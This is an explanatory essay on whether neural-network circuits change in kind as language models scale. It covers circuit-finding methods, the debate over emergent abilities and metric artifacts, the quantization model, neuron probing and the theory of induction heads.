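# Do the Circuits Inside Neural Networks Change in Kind as Models Grow?

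## Circuits, scale and what counts as a change in kind

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers measure its size in parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and they have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such a network's internal workings produce its output. This research is slow and expensive, so much of it has used small models. Whether the results hold for large models depends on how these internal workings change with size. A bigger model might run the same procedures with more parts and fewer mistakes, or it might run procedures that no smaller model has.

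*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that the same ninefold increase in parameters had very different effects on how models represent their reasoning, depending on the subject. This is evidence against what the paper describes as the default view of scaling, that extra parameters store more facts, patterns and rules of thumb, which add up to better answers. But the evidence concerns the geometry of representations, which could change while the underlying procedure stays the same. To tell whether the procedure has changed, researchers need a way to isolate it.

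### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it without overwriting what is there. A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. An MLP works on one position at a time, and according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, it often retrieves stored facts. After the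 last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If one ignores some rescaling steps, the stream after layer L is a plain sum,

h(L) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to L,

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and the bracket holds what the heads and the MLP of layer k wrote. Because the parts add up in this way, a researcher can remove or replace one term and watch what happens to the output.

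### How researchers find and test a circuit

The word "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a set of features, or patterns a network has learned to detect, together with the weighted connections between them. In one circuit, a car detector uses earlier features to detect windows above and wheels below. In language models, the nodes of a circuit are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two of them where the later one reads the earlier one's output. The circuit for a task is the subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on that task.

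A task in this sense is a set of prompts, the expected completions and a measure of success. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses one standard prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model should complete with "Mary". The measure of success is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

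Ablation, the bluntest way to learn whether a component matters, disables it and measures how far performance falls. Researchers may set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. Activation patching is more precise and takes three runs, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The first run records every activation on the original prompt. The second does the same on a corrupted prompt, for instance one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes John. The third uses one of the two prompts again but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other, and the rest of the network computes as usual. The component's effect is the measure before patching minus the measure after. If the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and drops to 1 when one head receives its corrupted value,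 the head's effect is 2. Writing corrupted values into the original run, known as noising, tests whether a component is necessary. Writing original values into the corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Networks also contain backup components that take over when another fails, so a head whose removal does no damage may still have been helping to produce the answer before it was removed.

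The faithfulness test applies the same idea to a whole circuit. Tigges and colleagues run the model on the normal prompt but replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt. If the model still answers Mary, the circuit is faithful. This is a severe test because a circuit often keeps less than 5% of a model's edges, and all the others then carry misleading information. Their search looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. It ranked edges by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, since patching each edge individually takes more runs as the model grows. Even with that shortcut, the search needed so much computation that they left out the largest models, at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which matter most to a question about scale.

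Even a faithful circuit explains only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. A second procedure could operate in the unexplained part. A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strict the test is. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even though the search selected only some of them. Makou and colleagues found that this leniency raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

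### Parameters, training tokens and time within a run

"Scale" can mean several things. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues that covers computation, parameters and the size of the training dataset. For circuits, it is useful to separate the number of parameters, the total number of training tokens, and time within one run. Total tokens distinguish finished models with different training budgets, while time within a run distinguishes early and late snapshots of one model. That time can pass without new data when the model goes over the same examples repeatedly, as in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training set.

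A change can be abrupt along one of these axes and smooth along another. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models of widely varying sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens and released with snapshots from during training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random initialisations of each. These heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens in all four sizes, and a single curve based only on training step, not model size, accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads therefore appear within a short stretch of training, and increasing model size shifts and stretches the same curve.

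In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As training went on, all the models passed through the same phases, with predictions that matched the statistics of progressively longer word sequences. This is evidence against a critical model size for ordinary word prediction, but weaker evidence against one for rare skills, which would barely affect an average over running English text.

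The reverse pattern could also occur, with a skill missing at one size and present at the next but developing gradually while the larger model trained. Comparing finished models cannot reveal this, and it can also make a difference in design look like an effect of size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, a family whose attention heads share some of their parts, at sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. How concentrated a circuit was in a few heads depended more on the family than on the size.

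### Behaviour, components and algorithm

We also need to specify whether a change is in the model's behaviour, its components or its algorithm. Behaviour is what the model outputs. Components are the particular heads and MLPs that produce the output. The algorithm is the sequence of steps that produces the output, regardless of which components carry them out.

Components can change while everything else stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed a 160-million-parameter Pythia model through training on a task where it must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The task relies partly on successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence. Late in training, the main successor head stopped doing this and a head in another layer took over, without a matching drop in performance.

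Makou and colleagues tested this much more extensively. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the right answer is D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control sample. They then ran an automated circuit search three times for each condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which looks like specialisation. Yet connections found with one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Activations from one band also worked in place of those from another.

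A method that couldn't detect real differences would have produced the same result, so the team also trained small transformers to follow two rules that required different computations, one copying from the prompt and the other recalling a memorised pairing. The method detected the difference in the six models where ablation had already confirmed that the rules used different components. The study did not examine specialisation within a component or at particular token positions. Even so, given this finding, two models that use different heads, or different numbers of heads, may well be running the same algorithm.

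Comparing circuits across models requires deciding what counts as "the same". Trott points out that an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so matching heads by number across models means nothing. He proposes comparing them by their function, their position in the network, when they develop in training, how they interact with other components, and where they lie in weight space. Of these, function and interaction come closest to describing the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different internal mechanisms can share one procedure when described at the level of the whole network. Any two networks that get the answers right run the same algorithm under a coarse enough description, but hardly any two do under a fine enough one, so a claim of sameness or difference depends on the level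 of detail at which it is made.

With that caution, a change is quantitative if larger models use the same algorithm but carry it out with more components or more accurately. A change is qualitative if larger models use a different algorithm or have a circuit that smaller models lack. A critical scale is a narrow range of model sizes within which a qualitative change happens. A phase change is an abrupt change within a single training run.

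| Level | Quantitative change | Qualitative change | Critical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Errors become rarer but stay of the same kind | The model succeeds on inputs the old method could not handle, or fails in new ways | The pattern of successes and errors switches between neighbouring sizes |
| Components | More heads and MLPs share the same jobs | A type of component appears that smaller models lack | The type is missing below the range and present above it |
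| Algorithm | The same steps, carried out more reliably | Different or additional steps | One set of steps explains the output below the range, another above it |

Behaviour gives the weakest evidence of a change in kind. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, but an ability could meet that definition even if the larger models use the same algorithm as the smaller ones and are just the first to execute it well enough to succeed.

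### Where the question comes from

The expectation that circuits carry over from one model to another is called the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues stated it as the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was mainly that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in several image networks of different design. It did not include language models or a series of models of increasing size. If the claim held in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and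 others do not.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) warns that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for the same task, a large network might hold many of them at once, and untangling them could become combinatorially hard. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge too. They find more support for the weak form, which bears most directly on whether a model's algorithm changes.

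The opposing view is older and comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. New properties appear at each level of complexity. One example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed inversion at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and sugar molecules of about 40 atoms never invert. The laws are the same and the rate falls gradually, yet it no longer makes sense to treat a sugar molecule as inverting. Anderson also noted that phase transitions become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. Neural networks are finite, so a critical scale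 has to be a narrow range of sizes rather than an exact point.

Steinhardt (2022) applied the argument to AI in a blog post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. The post uses *emergence* for qualitative changes that come from quantitative growth, and *phase transition* for cases where the change is sharp, along any axis. In one example, models translate after seeing a few sample sentences in the prompt. The GPT-3 family's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 5 to 25 between 100 and 400 million parameters. The earlier GPT-2 models followed a different curve, and Steinhardt took this to show that the model size a skill requires can vary with the training data. A follow-up a week later, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), described emergent behaviour as new capabilities that nobody designed and that arise simply from scaling. This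 evidence about behaviour is compatible with universality, since a large model could keep every circuit of a small one and add others.

To judge a claim that circuits do or do not change with scale, a reader needs to know what the experimenters varied, at which level they saw the change, and how many model sizes they compared. If the larger models also had more data or a different attention design, size may not be the cause. If the evidence is only a change in a score or a list of heads, the algorithm may be the same. Comparing two sizes can show a difference but not whether it appeared abruptly. Evidence for a critical scale therefore requires several sizes on either side of it, preferably with repeated runs at each, because the positions of heads vary even between models that differ only in their random starting weights. The choice of task can also affect the result, because a circuit comparison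 needs a task that the smallest model can already do. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which leave room for more algorithms, would show different trends.

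## Why scores can jump while learning is smooth, and the reverse

Researchers usually have a model's scores long before anyone has traced its circuits, but scores can mislead about how the model learns. A benchmark score can jump from one model size to the next while the underlying skill improves steadily. The usual example is arithmetic in GPT-3, the family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A loss curve can also fall smoothly while the model learns individual skills abruptly, one by one. In a toy problem about adding bits, hundreds of these abrupt gains can produce a smooth curve.

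### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on ten arithmetic tasks. In the main test, each prompt gave a few worked examples before a new problem, a format called few-shot prompting. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and the other tasks less than 10% of the time. The largest, with 175 billion, was reliable on two-digit problems and usually right on three-digit ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reported that on three-digit addition, models below 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% of the time and the 175-billion model 80%.

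In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance up to some critical size and then rises well above it. They listed three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion.

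These thresholds are less firm than they look. No GPT-3 model has between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steep rise could happen anywhere in that range or be spread across all of it. Wei and colleagues also warned that the same ability can have different thresholds in different models. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the 175-billion GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion LaMDA stayed close to it. They suggested that PaLM may have had better training data, and PaLM also splits numbers into single digits.

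### How a metric can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method can create the jump. Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Suppose that this loss falls smoothly as a power of the parameter count N,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.

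The probability of getting one token right is then p(N) = exp(−loss(N)), which rises smoothly too. But benchmarks of arithmetic usually give a point only if the whole answer is right. For an answer of m tokens, if errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^m.

The exponent m bends a gentle curve into a steep one. With answers of five tokens the numbers run as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
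|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

When a model's per-token accuracy doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, its benchmark score barely rises. On a test of 500 questions, the weaker model would typically get none or one right, so its score would look like zero. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 lifts the benchmark score from 3% to 33%. The average number of wrong tokens, in the last column, falls in proportion to the per-token error.

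The same calculation works backwards on GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition. If the three digits of an answer are equally hard and independent of one another, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Guessing digits at random would give 10%, so by this estimate the model with 6 billion parameters had already learned something about addition, and the later gains look like a continuation of that learning. The estimate is crude, because many three-digit sums have four digits and GPT-3's tokens do not line up with digits, but it shows that the jump in scores is compatible with steady improvement.

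Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Scores jumped with model size when answers had to match exactly. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance under exact match.

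They also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that an earlier list had claimed were emergent appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the score jumped when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off.

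They wrote that language models could still have emergent abilities, but that some of the reported ones come from the analysis. The evidence for smooth improvement in arithmetic is also thin, because it comes from four model sizes, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to token edit distance as a metric. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the edit distance is one token, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of what the metric rewards, but it doesn't show that the ability appeared suddenly. The argument that the jump comes from the choice of metric requires only some graded sign that small models were getting closer to the right answer.

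Berti and colleagues also question the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench. It divides the overall gain by the typical gain between neighbouring sizes, and the result must be above 100. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5. This is a good objection, but it also applies to their own proposal to lower the threshold to 20, which these models would still miss.

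Several abilities seem to jump under partial-credit metrics too, and Berti and colleagues name French-to-English translation as one. The evidence there is a BLEU score, the measure also used in Steinhardt's translation example. BLEU is weak evidence because the score can jump without any jump in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it multiplies together the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it has no four-word run.

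A better test uses a continuous metric and varies model size and training separately. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. They saved snapshots about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as the pre-training loss (the average loss over the training text) fell. On the other four, which are examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to rise.

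For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the options). Spreading the probability evenly over four options gives a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until their loss reached the threshold. The bend in the curve therefore does not come from all-or-nothing marking.

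The study is still weak evidence for a critical scale. The threshold is a loss value, and it was the same for the model with 1.5 billion parameters as for the one with 32 billion. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, larger models reach lower losses, so a loss threshold becomes a size threshold. Training the small model for longer would move that size threshold. The climb after the threshold was also gradual, so the curve changed slope but did not jump. The threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the text.

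Berti and colleagues summarise two further studies with different results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that models began to learn the biographies abruptly above a certain size, even when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Sun and Wang (2025) fitted curves to thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the leaderboard pools models with different designs and training data, so if their thresholds fell at different sizes, the pooled curve would be smooth anyway.

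Whether scores jump or rise smoothly with model size can depend on chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small transformers at each size on tasks such as addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer problems than they had seen. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, with few in between. According to Berti and colleagues, the probability of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size, although the most common outcome switched abruptly. Someone who trains one model per size can therefore see either a jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds, and the researchers found seeds that produced each.

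In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve "emergence" for a reorganisation inside a system that allows a new and simpler description of what it does. They do not require the change to be abrupt. Scores could therefore rise smoothly during such a reorganisation or jump without one, so identifying it requires looking at the circuits.

### What is known about the arithmetic circuits

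Researchers could query the GPT-3 models but not inspect their internals, so the evidence on how language models add comes from other models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that the models it studied use what its subtitle calls a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons in the MLPs respond to patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of particular answers. One neuron in layer 30, for instance, favours answers such as 5, 05 and 005. The study classed it under two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results with the pattern 005. No single neuron computes the sum, and the right answer gets the highest score when enough of these rules favour it.

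Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a tidier account of how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add. The models represent numbers as points on a helix and add two numbers by combining their rotations, much as some toy networks do for modular addition. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, since a neuron that responds to a repeating pattern of numbers could compute part of a rotation.

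*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) comes closest to comparing models across sizes, because it examined Meta's Llama 3 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. It found a separate pathway for each digit position, even in models that treat a number like 147 as a single token. But both sizes scored 100% on its additions and subtractions, so whatever change lets a model add had already happened below 8 billion parameters.

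*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested one model, Gemma-2-2b, with about 2 billion parameters, on addition problems of different lengths. The researchers expected a model that adds well to have learned a general rule, but found that this one had not. GPT-3's scores are consistent with that finding. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints results in which the 175-billion-parameter model got 80.4% on three-digit additions, 25.5% on four digits and 9.3% on five. Under the rough assumption that every digit of the answer is equally hard, those scores imply per-digit accuracies of 93%, 71% and 62%. A single procedure that handled each digit equally well would have the same per-digit accuracy at every length. So the simplest version of the metric argument, which assumes one per-token accuracy for each model, fails across problem lengths, even if it explains much of the jump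 between model sizes.

None of these studies compared the circuit in one family of models below, within and above the range of sizes where its scores climb. If a model adds using a bag of rules, a larger one might have more rules of the same kind, which would be a quantitative change, or it might switch to carrying digits properly, which would be a qualitative change. Either change could produce scores of 1%, 8% and 80%.

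### Sparse parity and the quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical form to the idea that a model collects more and more separate rules. It proposes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible modules, called quanta, each of which retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The quanta's frequency of use follows a power law, meaning that a few are needed constantly and many are needed rarely. As a network grows, it adds quanta that are useful less and less often.

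Multitask sparse parity is a task built to test whether networks can behave this way. It combines many small, separate subtasks. The input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines which subtask applies. Each subtask has its own fixed, hidden subset of the task bits, and the answer is the parity of that subset, which is 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. Suppose the second control bit is 1 and the second subtask uses task bits 2 and 7. If both of those bits are 1, the answer is 0, whatever the other task bits are.

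Parity suits the purpose because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits can still only guess, because the third bit decides the answer. The researchers used 500 subtasks, each the parity of 3 of 100 task bits, with frequencies that followed a power law. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

Averaged over subtasks, the loss fell along a rough power law as the networks grew. Networks learned individual subtasks only above a rough threshold size, which was generally smaller for more common subtasks. The trend was noisier for network size than for the amount of training data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. The score was cross-entropy loss, which is continuous, so the jumps on single subtasks did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

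The smooth average follows from the frequencies. Number the quanta from the most to the least useful, and let quantum k bear on a fraction p(k) of the examples, where

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Let the loss on an example be b if the network lacks the relevant quantum and a if it has it. A network with the first n quanta then has the average loss

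L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].

The bracket is the share of examples that still need a missing quantum. For large n one can replace the sum by an integral, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. This gives

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C of them. The part of the loss that training can still remove, L − a, therefore shrinks as a power law in model size, proportional to N^−α.

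Suppose α is 1, so that ζ(2) is about 1.645, and each quantum needs 1,000 parameters. When the network needs a quantum it hasn't learned, its loss is 1 bit, the same as guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. When it has learned the quantum, its loss is zero. A network with 10,000 parameters has 10 quanta and an average loss of 0.058 bits. With 100,000 parameters the loss is 0.0060, and with a million it is 0.00061. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss about tenfold, so a plot of loss against size on logarithmic axes is close to a straight line.

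Below 50,000 parameters, the network guesses on every example that requires the fiftieth quantum, and above that size it makes no mistakes on them. This complete change lowers the average loss by 0.00024, about 2% of the remaining loss, which is too small to notice on the overall curve.

Each subtask thus has its own small critical scale, and a smooth loss curve is not evidence against these scales. Whether crossing one counts as a change in kind depends on the level of description. A larger network has circuits that a smaller one lacks, but every circuit uses the same algorithm, computing the parity of three bits, and only the choice of bits differs. The model also predicts that large networks keep the quanta of small ones and add to them, which is a version of universality. A network that replaced an old method with a better one as it grew would contradict this prediction.

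### Does language work the same way?

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the weights that turn tokens into vectors), and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. For the first six sizes, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the size cut the loss by about 6%, but the seventh model departed from this trend.

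On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as in the parity task, but on most it fell at several. The researchers borrowed terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if one quantum decides it and polygenic if many quanta each help a little.

This evidence is suggestive, but the hypothesis is hard to refute. An abrupt curve can be explained by one quantum and a smooth curve by many, so no single curve could contradict it. The clean examples were also extreme cases from a very large pool. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in BIG-Bench, where some of the tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family may produce curves that look emergent by chance. A drop between two neighbouring Pythia sizes could also be due to chance in one training run.

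The best way to support the polygenic reading would be to break a smooth curve into its steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) does this over training time, with a method called POLCA. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension per weight. POLCA picks out particular directions in that space and works out how much of the change in each example's loss comes from movement along each one. It then groups examples whose losses change together along a direction.

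In many of the groups, the examples shared a grammatical construction. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Groups with smooth overall loss curves showed sudden drops in loss along single directions, at different points in training. When the researchers grouped examples by their ordinary loss instead, they found these drops only very early in training.

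Abrupt changes in two groups of examples can partly cancel when their losses are added together. Along one direction in weight space, the loss on appositive noun phrases (as in "my brother, a doctor") moved one way while the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the other. The improvement in one group was larger than the worsening in the other, so the total hides part of both. This leaves a gap in the case for smoothness, because a continuous metric on individual examples, meant to reveal the underlying change, can itself be a sum of abrupt changes. But a phase change within a training run need not have a counterpart between model sizes, and POLCA finds directions in weight space without identifying which heads or neurons a skill uses.

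### Neurons in seven sizes of Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked inside models of different sizes, though they studied neurons rather than whole circuits. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Their probes could use at most k neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary probe can use all of them. With k = 1, the probe uses only the single neuron that best tracks the property. They ran these probes for more than 100 features, from a file's programming language to a verb's tense, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

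A neuron's errors help show what it tracks. A neuron that is active only on French text, but inactive on much of it, may represent something narrower than French, such as French nouns. One that is active on all French text and a good deal else may represent something broader, or several unrelated things. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons by storing the features as overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

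On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but individual features varied. Some acquired a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others split into finer-grained features as the models grew, and many stayed the same or came and went without an obvious pattern. The first group resembles the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Features that split fit less well, because a quantum is supposed to be indivisible and splitting changes a feature's form.

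A new dedicated neuron is also weaker evidence of a change in kind than it looks. The smaller model may have represented the same feature in superposition across many neurons, in which case only the form of the representation has changed. Gurnee and colleagues hold that current methods can't conclusively show whether a neuron represents exactly one feature. Their probes also detect what a neuron correlates with, and ablation is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

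## Induction heads, which form suddenly during training

Copying from the prompt is a better test case than arithmetic because researchers know the circuit well, can recognise it in models of very different sizes, and have followed it through training. The circuit's central part is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

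### How the circuit works

Suppose the text so far is K 7 Q 2 K, where each symbol is one token. A sensible guess for the next token is 7, because 7 followed K last time. Two heads in different layers produce this guess.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so the vector at 7 encodes that K came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, compares a query, a vector computed from the current token, with keys, vectors computed at each earlier position. Its query at the final K encodes K, and its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote. The key at 7 therefore matches the query, and the induction head attends to 7, copies its identity to the final position and raises the logit for 7.

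| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote there | Matches the final K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | nothing | no |
| 2 | 7 | K | yes |
| 3 | Q | 7 | no |
| 4 | 2 | Q | no |

The procedure works whatever tokens take the place of K and 7, so it doesn't depend on a stored table of common pairs. This is why Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and raises that token's logit.

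Real circuits are less tidy. In the small model that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines, the circuit includes two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, reported replacing an induction head's attention with a simple version of the rule. This avoided about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row avoided another 10%.

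The test also groups together heads that work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this method, an earlier head finds the previous K and passes on its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2. The behaviour is the same, but the algorithm differs because of how the model encodes position, not because of its size.

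### Why one attention layer is not enough

To pick out 7, the head at the final K needs information that K came before 7. In the first layer, the key at 7 depends only on the token 7 and its position, so 7 gets the same score whether K or Q preceded it. An earlier layer has to move the information about K to that position before the head can match on it.

A one-layer model could still succeed by brute force. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that it would need a great deal. They measure size as the number of heads h, times the vector length m, times the bits of precision p. For sequences of n tokens, a one-layer transformer that always gets the answer right must have

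hmp ≥ c·n, where c is a positive constant.

The proof uses a communication problem. Alice has a string of k bits and sends Bob one message. Bob has a number i between 1 and k, which Alice doesn't know, and must state her i-th bit from the message. The message needs at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would give the wrong bit for one of them wherever they differ.

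We can build a sequence by putting one of Bob's tokens before each of Alice's bits and a ? at the end. Bob's token is ? before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The earlier ? comes just before Alice's second bit, 0, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs 0, the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens. Each weight depends only on the last token, the token it applies to, and their positions. The sums therefore split into a part from Alice's tokens, which she can compute alone, and a part from Bob's. Alice sends her part, which takes about hmp bits, and Bob finishes the calculation. Since her message must have at least k bits, and n is 2k + 1, hmp must grow in proportion to n. With two layers, the sums don't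 split this way, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's tokens contain information about Bob's.

Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. If the sequence grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the minimum size for one layer rises a thousandfold, while the precision that two layers need roughly doubles. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) showed that two layers are also enough for induction heads that match on any number of preceding tokens.

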